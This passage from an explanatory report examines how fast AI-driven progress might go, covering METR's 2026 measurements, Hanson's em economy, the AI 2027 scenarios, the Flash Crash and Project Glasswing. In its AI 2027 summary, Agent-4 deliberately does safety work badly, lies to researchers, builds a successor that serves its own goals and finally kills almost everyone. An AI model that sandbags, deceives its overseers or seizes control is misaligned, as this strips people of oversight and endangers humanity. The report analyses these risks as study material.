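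Competition adds to this pressure. Forethought expects that if one country waived its slow planning rules while others kept theirs, it would soon have most of the world's industry. Military rivals would have similar reasons to stop requiring human approval for their decisions.

How much Amdahl's law limits the world depends on how its activities fit together. The steps of a drug trial form a chain, so a slow step delays everything after it. Fields of research are often independent, so mathematics can advance quickly even if drug trials stay slow. The slow share of the work can also shrink. If AI takes over 99% of a job and does that part 1,000 times faster, the whole job goes about 91 times faster. Much of the disagreement about the pace of an intelligence explosion is therefore about how quickly the slow share will shrink, and for which jobs.

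### What measurements from 2026 show

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment and had access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on a set of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which meant Anthropic had made about two years' progress in one.

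METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain. Tasks that are easy to check may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

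Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed.

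Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The two figures could both be right. By Amdahl's law, if 55% of the company's research ran 12 times faster and the rest didn't change, the whole would go twice as fast.

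Other company figures measure how much of the work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Even if AI finished that 26% instantly, the company would work only 1.35 times as fast if the other 74% took the same time as before. This fits what METR heard in interviews, that most of the gain comes from AI helping people rather than working alone.

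On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

OpenAI told METR that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, according to an earlier METR report cited by Chan and colleagues. OpenAI gave more specific evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), which published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and the text in this case was OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Predicting text is a narrower skill than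 doing a job, so OpenAI's models aren't necessarily getting better at work seven times faster.

METR also tracks how long a task AI can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's time horizon as how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Horizons at first doubled about every seven months, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best models' horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If the trend held, horizons would reach a month of full-time work around August 2027.

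It is easy to read too much into time horizons. METR (2026) warned in January that the error had usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve working visually with a computer screen. Ord adds that a model could reach an infinite horizon just by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, without being as intelligent as a person. Other measures give mixed results. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but it found no acceleration on a fourth.

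The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, sharply shortened its timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All the forecasters involved now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast adds little independent support to the measurements. It also covers only what AI could do, not how soon the rest of the world would change.

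### The case for slow adoption

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If that is right, the measurements above mostly reflect the kind of task AI does better, because METR's benchmark estimates cover well-defined tasks.

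In software engineering, AI systems with high benchmark scores don't always make programmers more productive. Chan and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technological progress much, because someone still has to run the experiments, set up supply chains for special materials and follow the regulations.

AI companies adopted AI very quickly, as the change in who writes Anthropic's code shows. They are probably the easiest case because most of their work is digital, they know their own tools better than anyone, and a faster rival could ruin them. A hospital has to protect patients' records, train its staff and answer to regulators and courts, and it is unlikely to lose its patients to a quicker hospital within a year. So AI research could become ten times faster while hospitals change at about their present speed.

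Slow institutions would protect unaccelerated people from some kinds of sudden change. A firm that takes three years to reorganise gives its employees three years to look for other work. But some effects of AI don't depend on institutions adopting it. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, and Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Where attackers can act without anyone's approval and defenders can't, slow institutions would make an intelligence explosion more dangerous.

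## What do the detailed scenarios say would happen to ordinary people?

Two long scenarios describe what people would live on while technology advanced ten times as fast, and how much they would hear about it, details that a forecast of the speed alone leaves out. One is about an economy run by copies of human brains, and the other follows a fictional AI company and the American government through 2027.

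### An economy of copied brains

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that someone can scan a human brain and cheaply run a working copy, called an em, on a computer. Ems can run at different speeds and make exact copies of themselves, but nobody understands brains well enough to make more than small changes to them. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He tries to derive the rest of the scenario from standard results in economics, physics and other fields.

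Ems are computer emulations of particular people's brains, so an employer who needs another lawyer can copy a good one. Once ems of about 1,000 different people compete for work, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that all humans would quickly have to retire. People and traditional software are so different that each can be better at some jobs, but an em that outperforms a person at one job would probably outperform them at nearly all.

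That reasoning fits today's AI less well. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. Instead, AI systems already write most of the code at leading AI companies, while emulating a human brain is still hypothetical. Language models have different strengths from people, so by his argument people might keep some jobs longer than they would alongside ems.

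A typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. Running an em faster costs proportionally more, so a subjective hour of its thinking costs about the same at any speed. An em has a useful career of perhaps 100 subjective years before it becomes too set in its ways. At 1,000 times human speed, that career lasts about five weeks, during which the economy doubles once or twice. At 100 times human speed, the career lasts a year, and the em's job changes before it ends.

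The em economy doubles every few weeks, mainly because factories make the hardware that workers run on, so the workforce can grow as quickly as everything else. Fast thinking contributes less. Today a factory can build a machine in days, but a new worker takes about 20 years to grow up and train. Hanson bases the doubling time on how long today's factories take to produce their own weight in goods, and on how growth sped up between the foraging, farming and industrial eras. Three eras are thin evidence for a trend, but he also uses them to estimate that the em era would last a year or two. He doesn't know what would follow.

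### Retirement at human speed

Hanson expects human lives to change little during a two-year em era, while ems' lives become as different from ours as ours are from those of our farming and foraging ancestors. A typical em would run fast enough to fit about 20 full careers into those two years, while a person would only get two years older. Ems would also crowd into a few hot, dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to people. He thinks habits change mostly because people have to adapt to new circumstances. Competition and low pay would force ems to adapt, whereas people living well on their investments would feel little pressure to do so.

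That comfort depends on owning assets. If the economy doubled every month and savings grew at the same rate, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Someone with no savings would still have nothing and would no longer earn a wage. Humans would be rich collectively, as Hanson told MIT IDE, but people without assets would depend on relatives, charity or the state. He recommends that everyone get assets or insurance beforehand. He didn't expect ems soon, but thought the change might take only five years once it began, so waiting for clear signs would be a mistake. New welfare benefits could also come too late, because a government that took two years to pass one would finish as the era ended.

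Faster ems would have higher status because they would cost more to run, managers would run fast to supervise more workers, and faster ems would tend to occupy the city centres. Hanson expects speeds to bunch into levels about eight times apart, forming distinct classes. A person would be more than three levels below a typical em. He thinks giving each em one vote would work badly, but weighting votes by speed might work. If people voted on the same terms, one person's vote would count for a thousandth of a typical em's.

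Some minds would be slower than humans, because retired ems could slow down to save money. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that halving an em's speed halves the computing it needs but not the memory, so slowing down stops saving much once memory is the main cost. Hanson's middle estimate for that point was a ten-billionth of human speed, at which a two-year era would seem to last about six thousandths of a second. He notes that slow retirees and humans could both live only as long as the em civilisation around them stayed stable.

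### Caplan's reply

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in June 2016 that Hanson's lurid language hid the good news that biological humans would enjoy immense prosperity. He estimated that only about 2% of *The Age of Em* was about them. He also thought that people would stay in charge of politics and business if ems had robot-like personalities.

He was much more worried about ems that were psychologically like humans. They would vastly outnumber people, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. Ems would also live through years in a day, so a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up quickly in human time.

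Suppose a generation is 25 years. At 1,000 times human speed it takes about nine days on the clock, so a two-year era holds 80 generations. If each has a 0.5% chance of starting a war with humans, the chance of war at some point is

1 − 0.995^80 ≈ 33%

A risk of 0.05% in each generation would bring the total down to about 4%.

Caplan also doubts that the world economy will ever double in a year, let alone a month, because of political, technological and social bottlenecks. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck couldn't be doubled in a year, however much technology progressed. If Caplan is right about growth, his own worry becomes more serious, because a slower em era might also last longer. Over ten years, or 400 generations, a 0.5% risk in each generation would add up to about 87%.

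The calculation gives every generation the same, independent risk. Caplan expects the risk to rise as ems develop an identity of their own and lose their ties to people. But it could fall, since ems that have had no reason to attack for 40 generations may have none in the next 40. It may also depend partly on events at human speed, such as elections or the building of weapons. Hanson adds that most ems would be subjectively 50 or older, which lowers the risk of war, but also poor, which raises it.

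### AI 2027, from the inside and the outside

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that starts in mid-2025 and leads to an intelligence explosion in 2027. The team extrapolated trends in computing power and AI ability and estimated how much AI would speed up its own development. Then they repeatedly asked what would happen next, starting over many times until they found the result plausible.

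The main developments in *AI 2027* deserve more trust than the details. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said the team tried to choose the most likely course for the timing, the government's involvement and whether the AI's goals went wrong. They then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. For example, they put the probability that the AI would develop the particular goals in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%.

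AIs gradually take over the work of the staff at OpenBrain, the fictional leading company. In January 2027 each researcher manages a team of AIs. By March the company has 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 working at 30 times human speed, and people need several days to check what it does in one day. By June OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every month, and most of the staff can't usefully contribute. The best researchers still have better judgement than the AIs about what to study. But when they suggest an idea, they often get an immediate report that the AIs tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. They work in shifts around the clock, and wake up to find that the AIs made another week's progress while they slept. Removing the humans altogether would slow research by half.

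In September, 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, run at about 50 times human speed, so each does about a year's thinking every week. Algorithmic progress is also about 50 times faster than normal, limited by the computing power available for experiments. The staff can barely follow, and they now oversee the AIs roughly as the board of directors oversees the company.

The government knows more than the public but is slow to understand what is happening. In January only a few dozen officials know what OpenBrain's best model can do. By May the President has seen an early version of Agent-3, but most politicians and officials still underestimate the pace of AI progress. Britain's AI safety institute is not told about the unreleased models, because its agreement with OpenBrain lets it test only models released outside the company. In August the White House accepts that an intelligence explosion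 is under way. Officials worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and a small group plans for an AI that escapes control. The public gets job training programmes and unemployment insurance.

In *AI 2027*, ordinary people get their first real look at OpenBrain's advanced AI in July, when the company releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. People know something big is happening but disagree about what it is. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers. One American in ten, most of them young, considers an AI a close friend. 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, and 60% disapprove.

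Ordinary people first hear of Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*. By then Agent-4 has been running for about a month, or about four subjective years. OpenBrain's safety researchers wrote the memo after hearing of several warning signs. One came from Agent-3, which the company uses to check Agent-4. It had found that adding random noise to Agent-4 improved its work on some safety problems, which suggested that Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose. After the leak, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

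The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* defends a forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. It predicts that the most frightening AI abilities would stay secret, and notes that climate change had recently scored 1%. On this forecast, public alarm in the scenario depends heavily on one employee's decision to leak a memo.

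### Six votes to four

A committee of company managers and government officials then decides whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has two endings, and the vote is 6–4 in both.

If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. By December 2027 the most powerful officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing it would feel like losing both a laptop and a best friend. The economy is booming and politics has become friendlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

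In 2028 AI takes people's jobs, but government payments are so generous that they are happy to be replaced. Some move to special economic zones to build robot factories, where Agent-5 directs each step through their phones and smart glasses. By late 2029 there are cures for most diseases, and nearly everyone receives a luxurious basic income, a regular payment that doesn't depend on work. Leaders still hold office, but only for show. In mid-2030 the AI needs the remaining land and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

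If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain stops copies of Agent-4 from sharing memories and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying. The company shuts it down and builds models that reason in readable English. The first of these speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect its lead, the government closes the AI projects of five American rivals and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

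This gives the staff only a few months. By April 2028 a new model, Safer-4, is far better than the best people in every field, and hundreds of thousands of copies are working at 40 times human speed. AIs tutor the technical staff, who still fall further behind. The staff can't be sure that Safer-4 is safe, because AIs wrote most of the tests.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, superintelligent AI turns out to be safe. America and China make peace, both American parties promise a basic income to people who lose their jobs, and the 2028 election is mostly fair. By 2029 poverty is disappearing even in developing countries, though people who own the right AI shares become far richer than everyone else. Most people have a superintelligent adviser on their phones, which tries to answer honestly except on certain subjects. But 10 to 20 executives and officials control the AIs. Kokotajlo and colleagues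 leave open whether this group gives up its power, and think its members would probably know by 2030, even if outsiders couldn't tell. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the scenario in 2026, call this outcome an irreversible concentration of power, which is a stronger claim than the scenario makes.

The team found the continuing race more plausible. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, in case two or three extra months were not enough to make the AI safe, but couldn't find a version in which the international politics seemed realistic. The happy ending therefore needs some luck, and they don't recommend it as a plan.

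### How the scenario looked by late 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. If the 65% pace continued, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the scenario would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slowed as they expected. In July they raised the figure to about 75%.

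The team brought its forecasts forward in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress to calculate that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the story doesn't reach until five months later. The story was too fast about most of 2025 but, if METR's rough estimate is right, too slow about AI speeding up AI research, which is the feedback that matters most.

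In AI 2027, OpenBrain starts out three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top companies at zero to two months. This mistake could matter to ordinary people, because a company with such a small lead would have less room to slow down, and the government would have to restrain several projects instead of one.

Critics have also questioned the pace of the later stages. The scenario compresses what the team thought would be about 100 years of human research into roughly one year. The blogger Steve Newman called this a bet against Amdahl's law, because a single bottleneck could prevent such a speedup. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that AIs better than the best researchers could do every task that people do, leaving computing power for experiments as the main constraint.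 Better-chosen experiments, he argued, might get 100 times more out of the same chips. If Newman is right, the government and the public might have years instead of months to react to each new model.

These checks are about the speed of AI progress, so they provide almost no evidence on whether a government would pay a generous basic income or whether a committee would give up control.

In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, their account of what should happen instead, in which America and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one year.

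### Income, safety, awareness and a say

| | *The Age of Em* | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No wages; rich on average, but nothing guaranteed for people without assets | Jobs vanish; luxurious basic income by 2029 | Jobs vanish; generous basic income and a widening wealth gap |
| Safety | Depends on the stability of em society | Almost everyone dies in 2030 | Peace and cures for many diseases |
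| Awareness | At typical em speed, 1,000 years pass for each human year | Secrecy until a leak, then false reassurance | Secrecy until a leak, then partial openness |
| Say in decisions | People own most of the wealth but are marginal to em society | Leaders approve what the AI recommends | Elections continue, but a small committee controls the AIs |

In all three scenarios, wages disappear but the average person still ends up richer. Hanson's humans live off their property, which leaves out people who have none. In *AI 2027* they live on government payments, which reach almost everyone but last only as long as whoever controls the AIs allows. The payments are also one of the less certain parts of the scenario, since they depend on politicians becoming unusually generous under AI guidance. Hanson can derive falling wages from competition between copies, but no comparable argument shows that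 governments would share the proceeds.

The two endings of *AI 2027* also show that people could learn little from their living standards about which ending they were heading for. In both, an ordinary American in 2028 loses their job, receives generous support and hears about new medicines every week, and Kokotajlo and colleagues describe those months in almost the same words.

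## Can people and institutions make good decisions when events speed up?

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect a century of technological progress within ten years, asked how well people could govern during such a decade. In their thought experiment for Forethought, all the discoveries and upheavals from 1925 to 2025 happen in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the Moon by mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926. The Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb starts that October, and the United States bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. After the war, the world comes close to nuclear war more than once a year.

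If the Cuban Missile Crisis, a standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union over Soviet missiles in Cuba, had happened ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. The Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain, who wrongly thought war had begun, out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and adviser, later wrote that if they'd had to decide in 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

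Faster technology wouldn't shorten a real crisis this neatly, because ships would still take days to reach Cuba and leaders would still have to talk to each other. And if everything sped up, including human thought, history would come out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances from 1925 to 2025 at its real historical pace but everyone is awake for only 1 hour 40 minutes a day. The 13 days of the crisis would then contain less than 22 waking hours. This is closer to what they expect, because people fall behind technology. In the decade they forecast, new weapons, movements and disputes would arrive much more often, and people would have no more hours in the day to deal with them.

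Institutions could try working more hours. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill considered a Congress that sat around the clock, with members taking shifts. He thought this would help but fall far short of what was needed, and that agreeing to it would take too long. Each shift would also have to catch up on what the others had decided.

### Steering by old information

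Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for the difference in speed between a process and whatever is meant to control it. A late response can be less effective than a prompt one, and it can also make things worse.

Suppose a boat is 10 degrees off course, and at each step the helmsman turns it back by the number of degrees the compass shows. If the compass is up to date, one turn fixes the heading. If the reading is one step old, the helmsman keeps turning after the boat has straightened, and it swings 10 degrees to either side forever. If the reading is two steps old, the swings grow to 20 degrees on one side, 40 on the other, then 70 on the first. The delay alone causes these swings, since the helmsman follows the same sensible rule each time. Turning by half as much would steady the boat even with the two-step delay, but it would take much longer than one turn to settle.

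Like the helmsman, a regulator with year-old data would do best to make small corrections, but a problem that has been growing for a year creates pressure for large ones. Sandberg adds that a controller that tracks a slow-moving target well may lose it when the target speeds up, and can then be worse than having no controller.

Large organisations have long dealt with such gaps by letting people close to events act on their own. An empire couldn't hold a province that could raise an army before the capital's soldiers arrived, so emperors gave power to local governors. Modern countries have slow constitutions, faster laws and still faster policies and customs. Sandberg thinks such layers work as long as each one can observe and correct the next. He suggests this oversight may have broken down before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators didn't understand the new financial products they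 were supposed to supervise.

The other gap, which Sandberg calls ethical, is between the speed of computers and the speed at which people work out what they want the computers to do. Drone pilots already face it. Deciding responsibly whether to fire takes time, but as the rest of the system gets faster, the pilot becomes its slowest part. The pilot then gets blamed for both poor performance and any wrongful killing. Nuclear missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which is long enough for a phone call between leaders, but they take only about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi.

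Automating the response to a missile warning would close the cybernetic gap, but nobody would have considered whether to retaliate in the actual circumstances. Automated systems also still need information, and a decision made sooner usually rests on less evidence, so a very fast system may simply make mistakes earlier.

### What a 90-day delay costs

If a problem grows exponentially, its growth before anyone acts depends only on how the delay compares with the doubling time:

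Growth during the delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If an agency takes 90 days to respond to a problem that doubles every year, the problem grows to 1.2 times its original size before the agency acts, which hardly matters. A problem that doubles every 90 days grows to twice its original size in that time, and one that doubles every two weeks grows to about 86 times its original size.

| The problem doubles every | Growth before a two-week response | Growth before a 90-day response | Growth before a one-year response |
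|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.03 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 90 days | 1.1 times | 2 times | 17 times |
| Two weeks | 2 times | 86 times | 70 million times |

Nothing real would grow 70 million times. A computer worm, for example, would run out of computers to infect first, so the agency would arrive after the damage was done.

Faster responses also help much more when events are fast. If the agency cut its response time from 90 days to 45, a problem that doubles every two weeks would grow 9-fold instead of 86-fold, while one that doubles every year would grow 1.09-fold instead of 1.19-fold. An agency that has dealt only with slow problems would therefore have had little reason to become faster.

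### The Flash Crash

Financial markets are the best place to study cybernetic gaps, because computers have traded there at superhuman speed for years and exchanges record every trade. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

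At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with investors already nervous, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Mother Jones (2010) identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm. The program set its rate of selling at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.

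High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth. That raised the trading volume, so a program that sold a fixed share of volume sold faster, although few new long-term buyers had appeared. By 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, long-term sellers had sold about 80,000 contracts and long-term buyers had bought about 50,000. The price fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28.

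At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds, because waiting sell orders would otherwise have pushed the price too far at once. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The price had just reached its lowest point of the day, and it began to recover when trading resumed, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51. Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out what is happening in a market, but it was long enough for buyers to place orders. The exchange's staff had worked out this response beforehand, when they wrote the rule. Sandberg calls such prepared responses "cached" actions, and they are about all that people could use in the faster of Bostrom's takeoff scenarios.

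The pause covered only the E-mini. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in three companies whose shares were falling, which sent orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers, according to *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the futures exchange CME Group's own account. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent at 2:47:54. The Dow Jones index fell as much as about 9%, too little to trigger the rules that stop trading everywhere. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion. By 3:08 most prices had returned to normal.

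CME Group found no sign that high-frequency traders had caused the crash, but it earns money from their trading. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of individual transactions and found that these traders behaved much the same during the crash as on the three days before it. In a post for LSE Business Review, the researchers explained that the traders didn't take on large holdings to absorb the selling, and tended to sell just before prices fell. So the market crashed even though the fastest traders weren't malfunctioning, and a supervisor who checked each firm separately might have found nothing to correct.

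### Circuit breakers and their limits

The regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. Within two weeks they were designing new safeguards with the exchanges, and in June 2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The full report came out at the end of September.

The first rule reacted only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could trigger a halt. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the agency approved a better version in May 2012, and it took effect in April 2013, almost three years after the crash. The new rule blocks trades outside a band around the share's recent average price, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price doesn't return to the band within 15 seconds. The SEC also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market from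 falls of 10%, 20% and 30% to falls of 7%, 13% and 20%.

People took years to perfect stock-market circuit breakers, which respond in seconds. This precedent is encouraging because it means slow institutions can control fast processes by setting automatic limits in advance. But the designers had just seen the failure they wanted to prevent. Sandberg points out that a circuit breaker stops only the events its designers described, and may give a false sense of safety about others. Share prices are also unusually easy to measure, and nobody has an equally good number for the danger posed by a new AI system.

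People could also undo much of the damage, whereas nobody can undo the release of a virus. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from the market.

### Faster than a chess grandmaster

Most fast price swings are too brief for anyone to see. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 cases between 2006 and 2011 in which a share's price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. That is an average of at least a dozen per trading day.

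People usually need about a second to notice something and react, and a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate. An earlier version of the study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), found that the pattern of price swings changes at roughly this timescale. Swings lasting more than a second fitted the statistical pattern known from slower price movements, while shorter ones didn't and were far more common. About ten times as many lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000.

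Johnson and colleagues explain the change with a simple model of crowding. Each trader looks at whether the last m price movements were up or down and chooses among 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. A program that must react within milliseconds has little time to study the past, so m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, so with 1,000 traders an average of about 60 use each one and buy or sell together by accident. If m is 12, there are 8,192 strategies and traders seldom use the same one. Doubling the number of traders doubles the size of typical price swings in the crowded case but raises it by only about 40% in the uncrowded case. People slow the market down but also make it more varied, so the model suggests that removing them could change how a system behaves as well as how quickly.

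Later research casts doubt on this explanation. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single order caused most of the price change in at least 60% of such events, so a chain reaction among machines could have played only a small part in them. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 across 100 heavily traded shares. Much of the rise came from American Airlines, which had 444 of the 2021 events on a single day of frenzied trading. The paper also found that the gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event, a sign that few people or programs were offering to trade. A large order from anyone, human or machine, could then move the price sharply.

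Nobody can step in to stop one of these swings, whoever starts it. Fewer than 40% of the events Braun and colleagues studied fully reversed within the next 100 trades. But they usually move the price of a single share by about 1%, and markets have kept working despite them. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, about a dozen a day were still occurring years later, and many traders had stopped counting them.

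Speed can also make it rational to react to false news. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet commemorating the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and oil prices jumped as if a new war had begun. Sandberg notes that checking the message would have taken too long, and that once prices were moving, even a trader who knew the truth had reason to follow them.

### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

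Software security in 2026 is a slower but perhaps more relevant case, because the fast side was AI doing expert work. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for security flaws. Part of this work covered more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that the model had found an estimated 23,019 flaws in these projects, 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that about 91% were real flaws. People had to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it was and write a report, so Anthropic had told maintainers about only 530 serious flaws. The maintainers had fixed 75 of them, and some asked Anthropic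 to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

| 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May (serious flaws only) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| June | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| September | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |
| November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |

The June figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The November figures come from a later count by Garrity's firm, VulnCheck, reported in *Infosecurity Magazine*.

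The number of flaws reported more than doubled between September and November, while the number fixed hardly changed. But Anthropic updates its public list rarely and in large batches, and the list probably misses some fixes. In September the list showed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Even 421 is less than a fifth of the flaws reported by then.

Some reports in the backlog are false alarms or describe minor flaws. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports, and only one turned out to be a security flaw. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its length suggests, but someone still has to examine each false alarm before dismissing it.

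Companies that could change their own code moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Businesses using a different Claude model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says this was largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The delay therefore came more from how people divided up the work than from how fast any person could think.

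By long-standing convention, whoever finds a software flaw waits 90 days before making it public, or until about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, to give users time to update. The delay protects users only if attackers don't find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic expects many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, which would make attackers more likely to find it.

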